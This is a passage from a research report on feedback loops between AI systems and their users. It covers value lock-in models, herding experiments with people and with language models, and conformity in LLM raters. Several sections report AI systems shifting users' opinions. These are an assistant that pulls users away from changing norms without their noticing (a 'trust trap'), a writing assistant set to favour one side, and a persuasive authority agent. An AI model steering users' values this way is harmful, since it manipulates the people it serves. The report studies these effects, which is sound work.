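Solving the two equations directly gives a more useful threshold. With ten fully distinct classes, reference data split equally among them, and τ = 5, there is a single equilibrium when η is below about 0.43, so a company would need roughly 57% reference data to ensure one. At η = 0.5 there are eleven stable equilibria: one with all classes equal, and ten in which a single class supplies about half of the output. The levelling-off at half aeroplanes therefore looks like a milder lock-in, since users who had started with cats could have ended up with half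 cats.

The experiments can't settle this because they barely test the drift. At δ = 0.01, about 82% of the starting preference remains after 20 rounds. In the runs with η = 0.1, the generators' outputs had converged by then, but the simulated users' preferences had hardly begun to converge.

Even a unique equilibrium may be the wrong one, because it depends on the reference mix, η and how sharply users choose, but not on users' original preferences. People who wanted aeroplanes and people who wanted cats end up with the same pictures and, eventually, the same tastes. The equal split between ten classes came from the image collection, not from anything users had asked for. By the benchmark of independent and experienced choice, the equilibrium is only as good as the reference data. The system stays near something worth estimating if those data record what people chose independently after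 trying the options, but it settles on the company's guess if that is what the data record.

Reference data guarantee each class a minimum share of the output in every round, and this does not depend on a theorem about equilibria. If reference data make up a share 1 − η of training, each class's share of the output is at least 1 − η times its share of the reference mix. Wei and colleagues use this to protect four rare classes, aiming to keep each at 8% of the output or more. Users' picks make up 67% of training, and each rare class makes up about 24% of the reference data, which supplies the 8% even if users never pick those images. At round 20, all four classes were above 8%. Collecting the data cost about a third less than for an equal mix with 80% reference data, which also kept all four classes above 8%.

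Setting a floor is a sensible way to stop options from disappearing. It serves much the same purpose as exploration, since people can't come to like options they never see. However, whoever sets the floor has to decide which options deserve one.

### When a correct estimate goes out of date

An estimate can also start out accurate and become wrong because the world changes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, published in July 2026 by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, models this case. In the model, each user has a personal assistant that learns the user's values and also pulls the user back towards them. Meanwhile, social norms change, and people do best when their values fit the current norms.

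Let E stand for the norms, V for a user's values and M for the assistant's estimate of those values. Leaving out random fluctuations and other people's influence, the equations are

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = k\,(M - V) + g\,(E - V), \qquad \frac{dM}{dt} = u\,(V - M)$$

The user learns from the world at rate g, the assistant pulls at rate k, and the assistant updates its estimate at rate u. The paper calls k "alignment strength", which is an odd name for what is really influence. If norms move at a steady speed, the user ends up following them at a fixed delay of

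$$\frac{1}{g}\left(1 + \frac{k}{u}\right)$$

With the paper's default rates (g = 0.05, k = u = 0.1), the user's delay is 40 time steps, compared with 20 for someone without an assistant. The assistant's estimate is another 10 steps behind the user. A stronger pull always lengthens the delay, and a faster-learning assistant always shortens it.

Users in the model get little warning that the assistant is increasing their distance from the norms. They stop using it when its estimate differs from their own values, but that difference depends only on how fast norms move and how fast the assistant learns, not on how strongly it influences their values. At the default drift speed, they would still use the assistant 99.8% of the time, although it has doubled their distance from the norms. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap".

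They also describe their results as value lock-in, but the basic model mostly produces delay. When norms stop moving, the assistant catches up with the user, its pull disappears, and the user ends up where they would have been without it. In one simulation, a strongly influenced population (k = 0.5) seems stuck after a sudden change in norms, but the run ends 120 steps after the change. At the default rates, a single user would still have more than a third of the distance to cover by then, and would keep moving. In this report's terms, that is a slow correction, though it could still do plenty of harm if people spend decades catching up.

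The delay comes closer to causing lasting damage when norms depend on what people value, as laws and institutions do, because it then slows the norms too. If institutions respond to people at the same rate as people learn from the world, norms move at half their natural speed without the assistant and at a third of their natural speed with it. The paper calls this double stagnation.

In the model, the assistant's influence cannot do good. The assistant has information only about the user's past, so it can only pull the user backwards, and the result that the best amount of influence is zero follows almost directly from the set-up. An assistant that also learned about the changing norms could help people adapt faster. The model also treats current norms as the right target. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting a social change can sometimes be a moral necessity, but a user who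 resisted would still be worse off in their model.

One proposed assistant reduces its influence on the user and updates its estimate faster whenever the user falls behind current norms. This works well in simulations, but the assistant needs information about how far the user is from those norms, which it lacked in the first place.

### Should an AI learn from its users quickly or slowly?

Acemoglu and colleagues favour slow updating and Tomašev and colleagues favour fast updating because their models make different assumptions about evidence. In the network model, all the evidence arrives at the start and the truth never changes, so older data are cleaner. In the model of changing norms, people keep learning from a changing world, so older data go out of date. A developer would want to know whether people change their minds for their own reasons faster than they absorb the AI's output.

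In the model by Qiu and colleagues, the AI can be given the slow updating rule from the network model, so that it keeps 90% of its previous report at each step. In the example with 101 agents, stated confidence then grows by about 23% per step instead of doubling. The belief takes in more evidence before it becomes fixed and ends up about as accurate as an estimate from 980 measurements, roughly three times as many as before. But the threshold is still 1, which suggests that slower retraining improves the belief people get stuck with but doesn't stop them from getting stuck.

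Reference data raise a similar conflict. In the model by Wei and colleagues, a fixed reference mix protects the system because later events cannot change it. If people's values shift for good reasons, the fixed mix would also hold back that change, much as the assistant's stale estimate does. A company could collect new reference data every year, but the people supplying them would have spent that year using the AI, so the data could reflect its influence.

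In all four models, people and the AI end up agreeing, or very nearly agreeing, whether or not the value estimate was accurate, so their agreement is not an easy way to check the estimate. In the first two models they share a belief, in the third users want what the generator makes, and in the fourth the gap between user and assistant is too small to notice.

None of the papers measures its central quantities in real people. Nobody knows what λ₂ is for a typical chatbot user. Qiu and colleagues accompany their theory with simulations using language models and an analysis of ChatGPT logs, but neither estimates λ₂. The thresholds show what experiments should try to measure: how much people discount an AI's answer, whether they discount it further when they learn that it came from people like them, and how long it influences their preferences.

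## Experiments with people

Economists began testing herding theory in the laboratory in the 1990s. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt used the colour of a ball as the private signal. They had two urns containing balls of the same two colours. One colour made up two-thirds of the balls in the first urn and one-third in the second. The experimenters picked an urn at random, and six people took turns to draw a ball from it in private, put it back and announce which urn they thought it came from. Each person knew the earlier guesses but not the colours drawn earlier, and earned money for a correct guess.

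*Self-correcting Information Cascades*, a later paper by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, reports the results of 45 sequences of this game. In 64% of them, a cascade formed and lasted to the sixth person, and in 27% one formed and then broke. More than a quarter of the people whose own ball contradicted a cascade chose against the cascade. So did nearly 5% of those whose ball agreed with it, which is hard to explain except as a mistake.

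Six people are too few to show whether a cascade lasts, so Goeree and colleagues ran the game with students at Caltech and UCLA in sequences of 20 and 40. In some sessions each ball pointed to the right answer two times in three, and in others only five times in nine. Herding theory predicts that each sequence has one cascade, which lasts to the end. That happened in only 17 of the 206 sequences of 20 people and 8 of the 116 sequences of 40. Cascades usually broke within a few choices and formed again, between three and eight times per sequence on average.

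In 84% of breaks, the person who broke the cascade had drawn a ball that contradicted it. When a wrong cascade broke, the next one was right more than 21% of the time, whereas when a right cascade broke, the next one was wrong less than 6% of the time. Later cascades were therefore right more often than early ones. The correction was slow, however, because almost four in five wrong cascades that broke formed again on the same wrong urn.

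Goeree and colleagues explain this with the choice formula behind the Bradley–Terry model, in which people make more mistakes when they have little to lose. People whose ball contradicts a cascade lose less on average by breaking it, so they break it more often and every choice stays slightly informative. In an endless sequence, beliefs then converge to the truth. The explanation also fits an extra session in which each ball was right three times in four, so going against a cascade meant a large expected loss. Cascades lasted to the end in 28 of that session's 30 sequences.

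Suppose people broke cascades at roughly Anderson and Holt's rates, 25% of the time when their own ball contradicted the cascade and 5% when it matched. About 12% of people would then break a right cascade and 18% would break a wrong one. An AI system that knew those rates would need about 300 choices to tell a right cascade from a wrong one with a 5% chance of error. If everyone had gone by their own ball, about 22 choices would have been enough. A hundred choices inside a cascade would therefore have an effective sample size of about seven. That figure would be zero in the simple binary model, and a system that treats votes as independent would count it as 100.

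### Do people follow others as often as they should?

Someone who only wants to be right should follow others whenever their own signal is more likely to be wrong than right. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 experiments on the urn game and similar games, and found that most people stuck with their own signal when following others would have been the better choice. The average person went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded two to one.

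That much stubbornness would delay cascades. In Anderson and Holt's game, suppose the first two people make the same guess and the third draws a ball that suggests the opposite. With two signals against one, the odds that the third person's ball is misleading are exactly two to one. Herding theory predicts that this person will follow the others. With Weizsäcker's threshold, they stick with their own ball, and their guess still reveals it. If later people understand this, a cascade needs a lead of three signals instead of two. It starts after seven people on average instead of 3.6, and it is wrong one time in nine instead of one time in five. The third person gives up some expected earnings, but everyone who comes later has better information. Theorists had predicted this benefit of condescension.

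People may be less stubborn than this, though. *Do We Follow Others when We Should?* (Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel, 2012), a comment on Weizsäcker's paper, found a flaw in its method. Weizsäcker had estimated the value of following others from how often people's signals turned out to be wrong in each situation. Some situations came up only a dozen times, so luck in the draws could make following others look best when it wasn't. The method then counted people as stubborn when they were right to trust their own signals.

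To show how much this could matter, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues simulated players who understood the evidence correctly and made few mistakes. When following others was the better choice, these players followed them 88% of the time, but Weizsäcker's method would have given a figure of 61%.

Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then used the known contents of the urns to reanalyse 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, most of them from the same experiments. When people should have followed others, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis. They began following others when the chance that their own signal was wrong reached 61%, compared with 68% in the earlier analysis. Their mistakes also cost them little money. They earned 87% of what the best choices would have brought when they should have followed others, compared with 93% when they should have trusted themselves.

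With a threshold of 61%, the third person in Anderson and Holt's game would follow the first two, because the chance that their contrary ball is misleading is 67%. If each ball is right only five times in nine, that chance is 56% and the third person wouldn't follow. Under the corrected figures, then, cascades should still form quickly when private signals are fairly good, but not when they are weak. Practice may also reduce people's bias towards their own signals. In a separate experiment with almost 20,000 decisions, designed to give each participant plenty of experience, the same team found almost no such bias. If that holds outside the laboratory, the choices of a product's experienced users would reveal less of what they know than those of new users.

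### The Music Lab

Urn games have a right answer and private signals whose reliability everyone knows, but taste in music has neither. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts reported two experiments on the Music Lab, a website they had built. It offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 visitors, most of whom came from a website for teenagers. Visitors could listen to a song, rate it from one to five stars and then download it.

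The site randomly assigned each visitor to an independent group or to one of eight "worlds". Visitors in the independent group saw only the names of songs and bands. Visitors in a world also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song, with all counts starting at zero. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, each world listed them in one column with the most downloaded at the top.

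The separate worlds let researchers distinguish a song's appeal from its luck. If a song gets 6% of the downloads on an ordinary music site, people may like it, or a few early visitors may have happened to pick it, and nobody can tell which from a single history. In the Music Lab, the independent group's downloads measure appeal. If a song gets 2% in that group but 6% in one world and 1% in another, the difference between the worlds can't come from the song, the starting counts or the kind of visitor, which were the same in both. Some of the difference will be sampling variation. To allow for this, Salganik and colleagues split the independent group in half at random 1,000 times and measured how much the halves differed.

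The worlds differed more than the two halves of the independent group did, and in every world downloads were concentrated on fewer songs than in the independent group. Both effects were larger when the page ranked songs by popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. An AI system that learned from a single world would have mistaken the songs' luck in that world for appeal, and more downloads from the same world wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

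Ranking songs by popularity seems to have caused much of the herding. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the experiment with language models and reanalysed the human data. They tested whether a song's appeal or its downloads among the first 30 visitors to a world better predicted its later downloads there. For people, the early downloads were the better predictor only when the page ranked songs by popularity.

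Visitors listened to only about four of the 48 songs on average, so many of them never heard the songs at the bottom of the list. They had no private signal about those songs to suppress. Salganik and colleagues call their result "reminiscent of (but not identical to)" information cascades. It looks at least as much like the failure in experimentation theory where a good option loses because too few people try it.

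### Do popular mistakes correct themselves?

The Music Lab became a standard illustration of how early luck decides success. van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that this is only half the story, because early luck usually wears off. Let x be the share of past choices that went to the inferior option, meaning the one that fewer people would choose independently. Let P(x) be the chance that the next person chooses it after seeing that share. The inferior option can keep its popularity only if the process reaches a point where

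$$P(x) \ge x$$

Otherwise, each new group of people chooses the inferior option less often than the people before them, and its share falls. In van de Rijt's example, 15% of people would choose the inferior option on their own, but 95% of the early choosers happened to pick it. If the next people weigh their own taste and the crowd's equally, 55% of them choose it. Once they are as numerous as the early choosers, the overall share falls to 75%.

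Van de Rijt looked for P(x) in earlier experiments that had made an inferior or merely equal option look popular.

| Experiment | Share of earlier choices for the promoted option | Share of later choices |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the lengths of lines, everyone else wrong | 100% | 37% |
| The same, with one other person right | 87.5% | 9% |
| Urn game by Goeree and colleagues | 90% | 77% |
| Petitions with over a million signatures, against fewer than 100 | 99% | 52% |
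| Crowdfunding projects with four early donations, against none | 100% | 89% |
| Crowdfunding projects with four early donations, against one | 80% | 66% |
| Two glasses of the same wine | 100% | 66% |
| Wine with vinegar in it, against the untainted wine | 88% | 17% |

Every figure in the last column is lower than the one beside it. People were influenced, but not enough to stop the promoted option's lead from shrinking.

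The Music Lab data support the same conclusion. Van de Rijt split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared both with the independent group's ranking. The later half matched that ranking better in 15 of the 16 worlds. In the first experiment, the average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78, close to the 0.79 that an equally large sample of independent choices would have reached. When the page ranked songs by popularity, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.66, still below the corresponding benchmark of 0.75, so the correction was incomplete when the experiment ended.

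Salganik and Watts ran a harder test in a 2008 follow-up. In two new worlds, they let downloads accumulate and then secretly reversed the counts, so that the most popular song swapped its count and place in the list with the least popular. This introduced a mistaken value estimate into a working feedback loop. The swap favoured the less appealing song in 20 of the 24 pairs. Van de Rijt shows that in all 20, the better song then gained ground for as long as the experiment ran. Among the second half of visitors after the swap, the original top song received more downloads than the song that had replaced it, by 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

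None of these experiments ran until choices settled down, so van de Rijt added one that did. People recruited online chose between two options in each of seven pairs, after seeing which was more popular. Several pairs were matters of taste, such as wallpaper, modern art and music. Others involved a visual puzzle with a right answer or ideas for green technology. The options in each pair were hard to choose between, which should have made people easier to influence. In every trial, the option that people preferred when choosing independently eventually took a stable lead.

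This is good evidence against permanent lock-in from popularity counts alone, but weaker evidence that a system will get its estimate right in a useful time, because early votes stay in a running total. Suppose the 95% in van de Rijt's example came from the first 100 people. If later people give equal weight to their own taste and the crowd's, the inferior option loses its lead once about 520 people have chosen, but its share doesn't come within five points of the true 15% until about 25,600 have. If people give the crowd nine-tenths of the weight, P(x) is still below x, but the inferior option stays ahead until about 390,000 people have chosen. With the same weighting, a site that displayed only the latest 100 choices would, on average, reverse the lead after about 400 more, although chance could more easily create a new lead in such a small sample.

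In the Music Lab experiments, showing participants how often each song had been downloaded exaggerated the lead of successful songs. A system trained on these downloads could rank the songs correctly and still greatly overestimate how much more people liked the best ones.

Van de Rijt also assumes that people can always find the unpopular option. In the Music Lab, anyone who scrolled down could find even the song at the bottom of the list. But users can't choose blunt answers from a chatbot that has stopped writing them, so P(x) for bluntness is zero however much they would have liked it. Van de Rijt excludes such settings, giving limited shelf space and uneven media attention as examples.

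### A single early vote, and estimates made in company

Popularity can also mislead people who have the item in front of them and don't need to search for it. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor experimented on 101,281 comments on a social news site. They randomly gave some comments a positive vote and others a negative vote as soon as they were posted, and left the rest alone. The next reader was 32% more likely to vote for a comment with the false positive vote than for an untouched one, and the false positive vote raised final ratings by 25% on average. Readers tended to correct the false negative vote by adding positive ones.

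This asymmetry is a problem for anyone who trains an AI on ratings. Mostly the favourable errors lasted, so more data would not have removed the bias, whereas lasting errors in both directions might have averaged out over thousands of comments. But the effect didn't grow without limit. In an experiment van de Rijt had run with colleagues on product reviews, reviews with four planted positive ratings went on to receive no more ratings from other people than reviews with one, which suggests that extra early votes add little.

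Jan Lorenz and colleagues studied how knowing other people's numerical estimates affects one's own in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). They asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as the length of a border, and had them answer each one five times. Between rounds, some students saw the others' answers or the average answer, while the rest saw neither. The students who saw this information gave increasingly similar answers and became more confident in them, but their average answer did not become more accurate.

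The students' errors had become correlated. A system that calculated its margin of error from the spread of their final answers would therefore have become more confident, as the students did, without becoming more accurate. It would have done better to use their first answers. The questions were factual and the students had no new evidence to share, so the experiment doesn't show that discussion is useless when people can explain their reasons.

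### When the influence comes from an AI

In these studies, a person's choice affected others through a count, a list or an average. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot used a trained AI instead. Their paper, *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* at the end of 2024 and reports experiments with 1,401 people. In one, people briefly saw 12 faces and judged whether the group looked more sad or more happy. The sets of faces were balanced, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time, and a neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

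A network can easily enlarge a small bias. If people call an ambiguous set of faces sad 53% of the time, and the network always gives the likelier answer, it will call every such set sad. A new group of people started with almost no bias, judging 50% of the sets to be more sad, but judged 56% to be more sad after working with the network. When people saw other people's answers instead, their bias grew much less. This was partly because the network was more biased, and partly because people gave more weight to an answer when they thought it came from an AI.

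The experiment covers two links, from people's choices to an AI and then from the AI to other people's choices. But the second group's answers weren't used for further training, so the experiment can't show whether the bias would have kept growing, levelled off or faded. The question also had a factual answer, and people may be more willing to defer to a machine about the average of 12 faces than about what they enjoy.

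Experimenters studying questions of value have usually chosen the AI's slant themselves. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, while others used an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested text as they typed and that the researchers had set to favour one side. People who wrote with an assistant were more likely to argue its side, and their own opinions in a survey afterwards leaned the same way.

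Participants took the survey straight after writing, so the shift could have been brief, although moral judgments in the small experiment by Teng and colleagues were still different after two weeks. The shift towards AI that Shi and colleagues observed didn't depend on the chatbot being told to persuade. For a system that learns from choices, it matters whether people shifted because they learned what an AI can do, which brings them closer to the benchmark of experienced choice, or because they were persuaded, which moves them away from it.

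### How much of the loop experiments have closed

The Music Lab's second experiment created a complete feedback loop on a question of taste. The site ranked songs by their downloads, and the ranking influenced later downloads, which then updated the ranking. However, the site only counted downloads. It couldn't generalise from one song to another, as a reward model does, or stop offering a song. Each visitor could take part only once, so the experiment couldn't detect whether hearing the popular songs for months would change anyone's taste.

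Experiments with an AI in the loop have tested the links separately. Glickman and Sharot showed that training an AI on people's judgments can enlarge a bias and pass it on, and the experiments on writing and advice showed that an AI's output can change opinions and moral judgments. No one in these experiments retrained the AI on choices it had already influenced, so they don't show whether a mistaken value estimate would survive repeated retraining on real people's choices.

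The design for such an experiment already exists. Researchers would run several copies of the same AI, each retrained only on its own users' choices. A separate group would try the same options and choose without the AI's influence. As in the follow-up by Salganik and Watts, some copies would start with a deliberately reversed estimate. If those copies converged on what the independent group chose, the feedback loop would have corrected the mistake. If they did not, asking their users privately could help show whether they were deferring, had never tried the alternative or had come to like what they were given.

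The main obstacle to these experiments is the number of people they need. It took more than 14,000 participants for the Music Lab to get stable results for 48 songs, and each only had to visit once. Companies with millions of users could run several loops in parallel, but Meta developed its fifteen generations of chat models in a single sequence. Its randomised comparisons could show that a new version raised engagement, but not whether a different set of early users would have led to a different chatbot.

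## Experiments with populations of language models

Researchers who can't recruit thousands of people for every feedback loop they study can use language models instead. It is uncertain how well the models predict human behaviour, but their behaviour also matters because AI developers already use them in place of human raters. If the models favour whatever looks popular, their herding directly affects the estimate of people's values.

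### Language models as raters

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a set of reward models whose developers had language models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, label pairs of answers. The language models followed almost the same guideline as the human annotators and saw up to eight other pairs as examples. Labels from language models can work well. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) cites an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which training on a language model's preferences gave results similar to training on people's, for both summaries and conversation. It also cites a finding that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, although models acting as judges tended to favour longer answers and their own.

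Models can do worse on less familiar questions of taste. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tests whether they can predict where people prefer advertisements to appear in a chatbot's answers. Strong general-purpose models didn't predict this reliably. Qwen3-8B, a small model, was the weakest judge at first but outperformed them after training on people's votes.

A model that sees only two answers cannot follow anyone else's choice, although its errors may still correlate with those of other models, as Kohli found. Herding becomes possible when models can see other verdicts or popularity figures. This could happen when a panel of AI judges confers before voting, or when an AI agent shops on a page that lists bestsellers.

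### The Music Lab with language models

Hashemi and colleagues rebuilt the Music Lab for 13 language models. They used an AI music generator to make 48 new songs, so no model could have learned about them in training. Each agent was a fresh run of a model with a persona consisting of an age, a gender, a country and two favourite kinds of music. It saw the 48 titles and picked four, then read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Each recommendation added one to that song's count.

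Each model populated 17 separate worlds. In the independent world, 1,440 agents saw no counts. In eight weak-influence worlds of 720 agents each, agents saw the counts beside song titles, which were listed in random order. In eight strong-influence worlds of the same size, agents also saw the counts, but the most recommended songs were listed first. There were 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 across all models.

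The first of the two main measures is how far the recommendations in an influence world diverge from independent judgment:

$$D = \sum_i p(i)\,\log\frac{p(i)}{p_{\text{ind}}(i)}$$

Here p(i) is song i's share of the recommendations in that world, and p_ind(i) is its share in the independent world. D is zero when the two sets of shares match. With natural logarithms, D would be 1.61 if songs that together received 20% of the recommendations in the independent world received all of them in that world, in the same relative proportions.

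Under strong influence, the eight models that answer without a reasoning step averaged 1.62, while the five that work through intermediate steps first averaged about 0.5. The corresponding figure for people in the original Music Lab was about 0.3, equivalent to songs with 74% of independent choices receiving all the choices.

The second measure, unpredictability, is the average difference in a song's share between two influence worlds, taken over all pairs of worlds and all songs. For the models without reasoning, it was 2.9 percentage points under strong influence, which is large compared with the average song's share of 2.1%. About 70% of the recommendations would have to go to different songs to turn one world's results into another's, compared with 7% for random halves of the independent world, about 37% for the reasoning models and less than 35% for people.

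Divergence would be high but unpredictability low if popularity counts pushed every world towards the same few songs. Here both were high, so much of the outcome depended on early luck.

The models' average divergence was nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. People herded under strong influence partly because they didn't look far down the list. Most models picked about equally from all positions when the order was random, and they followed the counts even when popular songs were scattered through the list. Popularity came up in every log of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. The models' herding therefore looks more like deference than people's did.

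Some deference was reasonable, because earlier agents had read the lyrics of the songs they recommended, and an agent choosing its four songs to read could otherwise judge them only by title. When agents could read twelve songs instead of four, the models' average divergence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, but unpredictability fell by only 16%.

Hashemi and colleagues also measured how closely a song's later popularity matched the choices of the first 30 agents. The table gives the correlations under strong influence.

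| Population | Popularity and independent choices | Later choices and the first 30 agents' or people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models, average | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.12 | 0.998 |

With Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, the remaining 690 agents almost exactly reproduced the pattern set by the first 30. A system that learned from all 720 agents as if they were independent would have little more information than the first 30 supplied, and some of those 30 had already been copying.

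### Stronger models herd less

Models that scored higher on a composite benchmark of general capability diverged less from independent judgment, with a rank correlation of −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. The three highest-scoring models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5, were slightly less unpredictable than people under strong influence. The strongest models available in December 2026 are newer than all 13 tested and may herd even less.

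It is hard to tell whether reasoning or general capability explains the difference, because the reasoning models also scored much higher on average (32 against 11). DeepSeek-R1's results are weak evidence that reasoning helps. The model scored 19, lower than two of the eight models without reasoning, but diverged less than all eight under strong influence. However, GPT-5 nano, a reasoning model that also scored 19, did not diverge less than all eight.

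More capable models did not reliably correct themselves. People had passed van de Rijt's test of self-correction in nearly every world, but when Hashemi and colleagues applied it to models, some worlds moved closer to independent choices and others moved away. Under strong influence, the average change was near zero. This matters less for a model like GPT-5, whose popular songs were mostly the ones it recommended independently, than for Gemma 3 4B. The results also don't establish that lock-in is permanent, since a correction could come after the 720th agent.

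The models are easier to compare with each other than with people, because they all had the same songs and instructions. People listened to recordings, chose how many to hear and decided what to download, whereas the models read lyrics, always assessed four songs and made recommendations. All the agents in a world ran on the same model, so they differed only in their personas and in the randomness of their answers. Even in the independent worlds, the models concentrated their recommendations on fewer songs than people did. A group of different models might herd less, but the experiment didn't include one.

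### When models ignore the crowd

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026) found the opposite tendency. Hansen and Lee used language models to repeat a trading experiment first run with 32 finance professionals. In one version, news may have changed the asset's value to 0 or 100. If it has, most traders get a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and they also see earlier trades. The price reacts too weakly to those trades because the market maker who sets it doesn't know whether there was any news. So after several purchases, buying can be the better choice regardless of a trader's own signal.

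The professionals followed their own signals in 51% of decisions. Four language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, did so in 97%. Herding would have been more profitable in 37% of the models' decisions, but they never herded.

Their explanations show why. In one case, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used only the signal's 70% accuracy, valuing the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. The earlier trades raised the correct values to 96 and 83, so it should have bought either way. Like people's stubbornness in the urn games, this mistake costs the trader money but keeps the choices informative.

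The two experiments gave the models different prompts. Hansen and Lee stated the private signal and its accuracy, and asked what the model would do after each possible signal. In the song experiment, the agents first had to choose songs based on their titles and popularity counts, with no stated signal. Instructions and presentation also affected the results. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on making optimal decisions, the models herded in 47% of decisions. When they used red for good news and green for bad, the share of decisions that followed the signal fell to 51%. A test of whether a model herds therefore has to use the prompt and display the model will have when it rates answers.

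### Why telling models to stand firm doesn't work

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested remedies for conformity on 23 models that anyone can download. Each model first answered a question alone, then answered again after reading that several other models all agreed on a different answer. When the group was wrong, the models reversed 23% of their correct answers on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and 71% on short factual questions without options.

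A remedy that only makes a model keep its answers would also stop it from learning from others. Hussain and Nielbo therefore measured both resistance (how often a model keeps a correct answer when the group is wrong) and receptivity (how often it adopts a correct answer when it was wrong itself). Every prompt that called for an immediate answer improved one but reduced the other. The strongest published method raised resistance by 7.9 percentage points on the general-knowledge test but lowered receptivity by 15.3 points. Hussain and Nielbo's own prompt, which instructed models to decide on the merits and favour neither side, had much the same effect.

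The exception was asking models to reason step by step on subjects such as mathematics, where they could work out the answer. This raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6 points, but neither changed significantly on subjects that depend on recall. Working out an answer gives the model new evidence, whereas telling it to stand firm only changes how much weight it gives to the evidence it already has.

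This is discouraging for questions of value, since a model can't derive whether people prefer warm or blunt answers. But a developer who only wants to count the models' votes can avoid the trade-off by recording each model's answer before it sees any others. The trade-off remains when models are supposed to correct one another.

### A hundred agents and one authority

Qiu and colleagues, whose equations describe an AI and its users counting the same evidence twice, also simulated a feedback loop in ordinary language. They ran 100 agents on GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, and gave them opinions from Reddit on four contested topics. The topics were population decline, the quality of public debate since 2016, the Citizens United ruling on campaign spending, and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by staying on the US Supreme Court after her second cancer diagnosis.

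In each round, the agents consulted an authority that had read the group's opinions and replied with its own, and then they updated their views. The same model played the agents and the authority. A stronger model rated each view on a scale from 0 to 1, with opposing positions at the two ends. On all four topics, the group converged near 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg topic, agents who had started around 0.5 on average ended around 0.9.

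The instructions account for much of this. They described the authority as having expertise and the agents as keen to update, and assigned each agent a level of trust, such as "moderately high". They also required an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words. The authority had to choose one of the existing beliefs, so it could not summarize the disagreement. One agent with "slightly elevated" trust began with the view that Ginsburg's pride had harmed her legacy, but after a single consultation it held that her resilience justified her decision.

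Convergence would be likely even without a persuasive authority. If 100 agents are evenly split between two views, and in every round each agent copies the view of a randomly chosen agent, one view will disappear by chance after about 139 rounds on average, and the simulation ran for 200. The simulation also gave the agents no new evidence, so it doesn't test the threshold in the equations, where every user keeps making new measurements. To separate the effects of trust and copying, researchers would need to compare runs with high and low trust, and runs with an authority that couldn't see the group's views.

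"Extreme" is also relative to the scale. One end of the Ginsburg scale was the view that her decision was a personal choice that did not diminish her legacy, which is not a radical opinion.

In an earlier version of the simulation, agents learned from an AI tutor and added to a shared list of 100 statements. In two of three runs, a single topic eventually filled the entire list. Qiu and colleagues traced this mainly to a rule that cut the list back to 100 items after every round. The lock-in disappeared without the rule, and they dropped the design.

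### From simulated people to real ones

Models may also recognise the experiment they are in. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, revised September 2026) audits 576 simulation studies that use language models. Six recent models correctly identified the subject of the simulation from a study's instructions in about 65% of cases. Of the studies on conformity, 84% were recognised by at least half of the models. The models also judged that about half of all the instructions steered the agents too much, but these judgments agreed only moderately with human reviewers' judgments.

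The audit then repeated a herding experiment in which a model saw how many others chose each answer. The new version replaced the numbers with a round-table discussion, from which the model had to infer what the others believed. The odds that a model would change its answer were about 1.5 times as high in the original version. Recognition of the original experiment may explain part of the difference, but a discussion also shows less exactly how many others hold each view, so the models had less reason to follow the majority.

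These problems weaken conclusions about people more than conclusions about AI raters. A model that follows popularity counts because it has read about the Music Lab may also follow them on a real page, and its vote goes into the training data regardless of why it followed them.

Language models herded more than people when choosing songs but less than finance professionals when trading, so researchers can't apply a standard correction when they use simulations to predict human behavior. A simulation can still show that a feedback loop can cause lock-in under stated assumptions, and it can reveal a faulty design before anyone recruits participants. It can't measure how much people trust a chatbot, or whether months of warm answers would change what they like. The agents in the song experiment kept no memory from one run to the next, so they had no tastes that exposure could change.

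Hashemi and colleagues call for a matched experiment in which people read the same lyrics under the same four-song limit. Researchers could then measure how closely the models imitate people, at least on this task.

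## Evidence from systems in use

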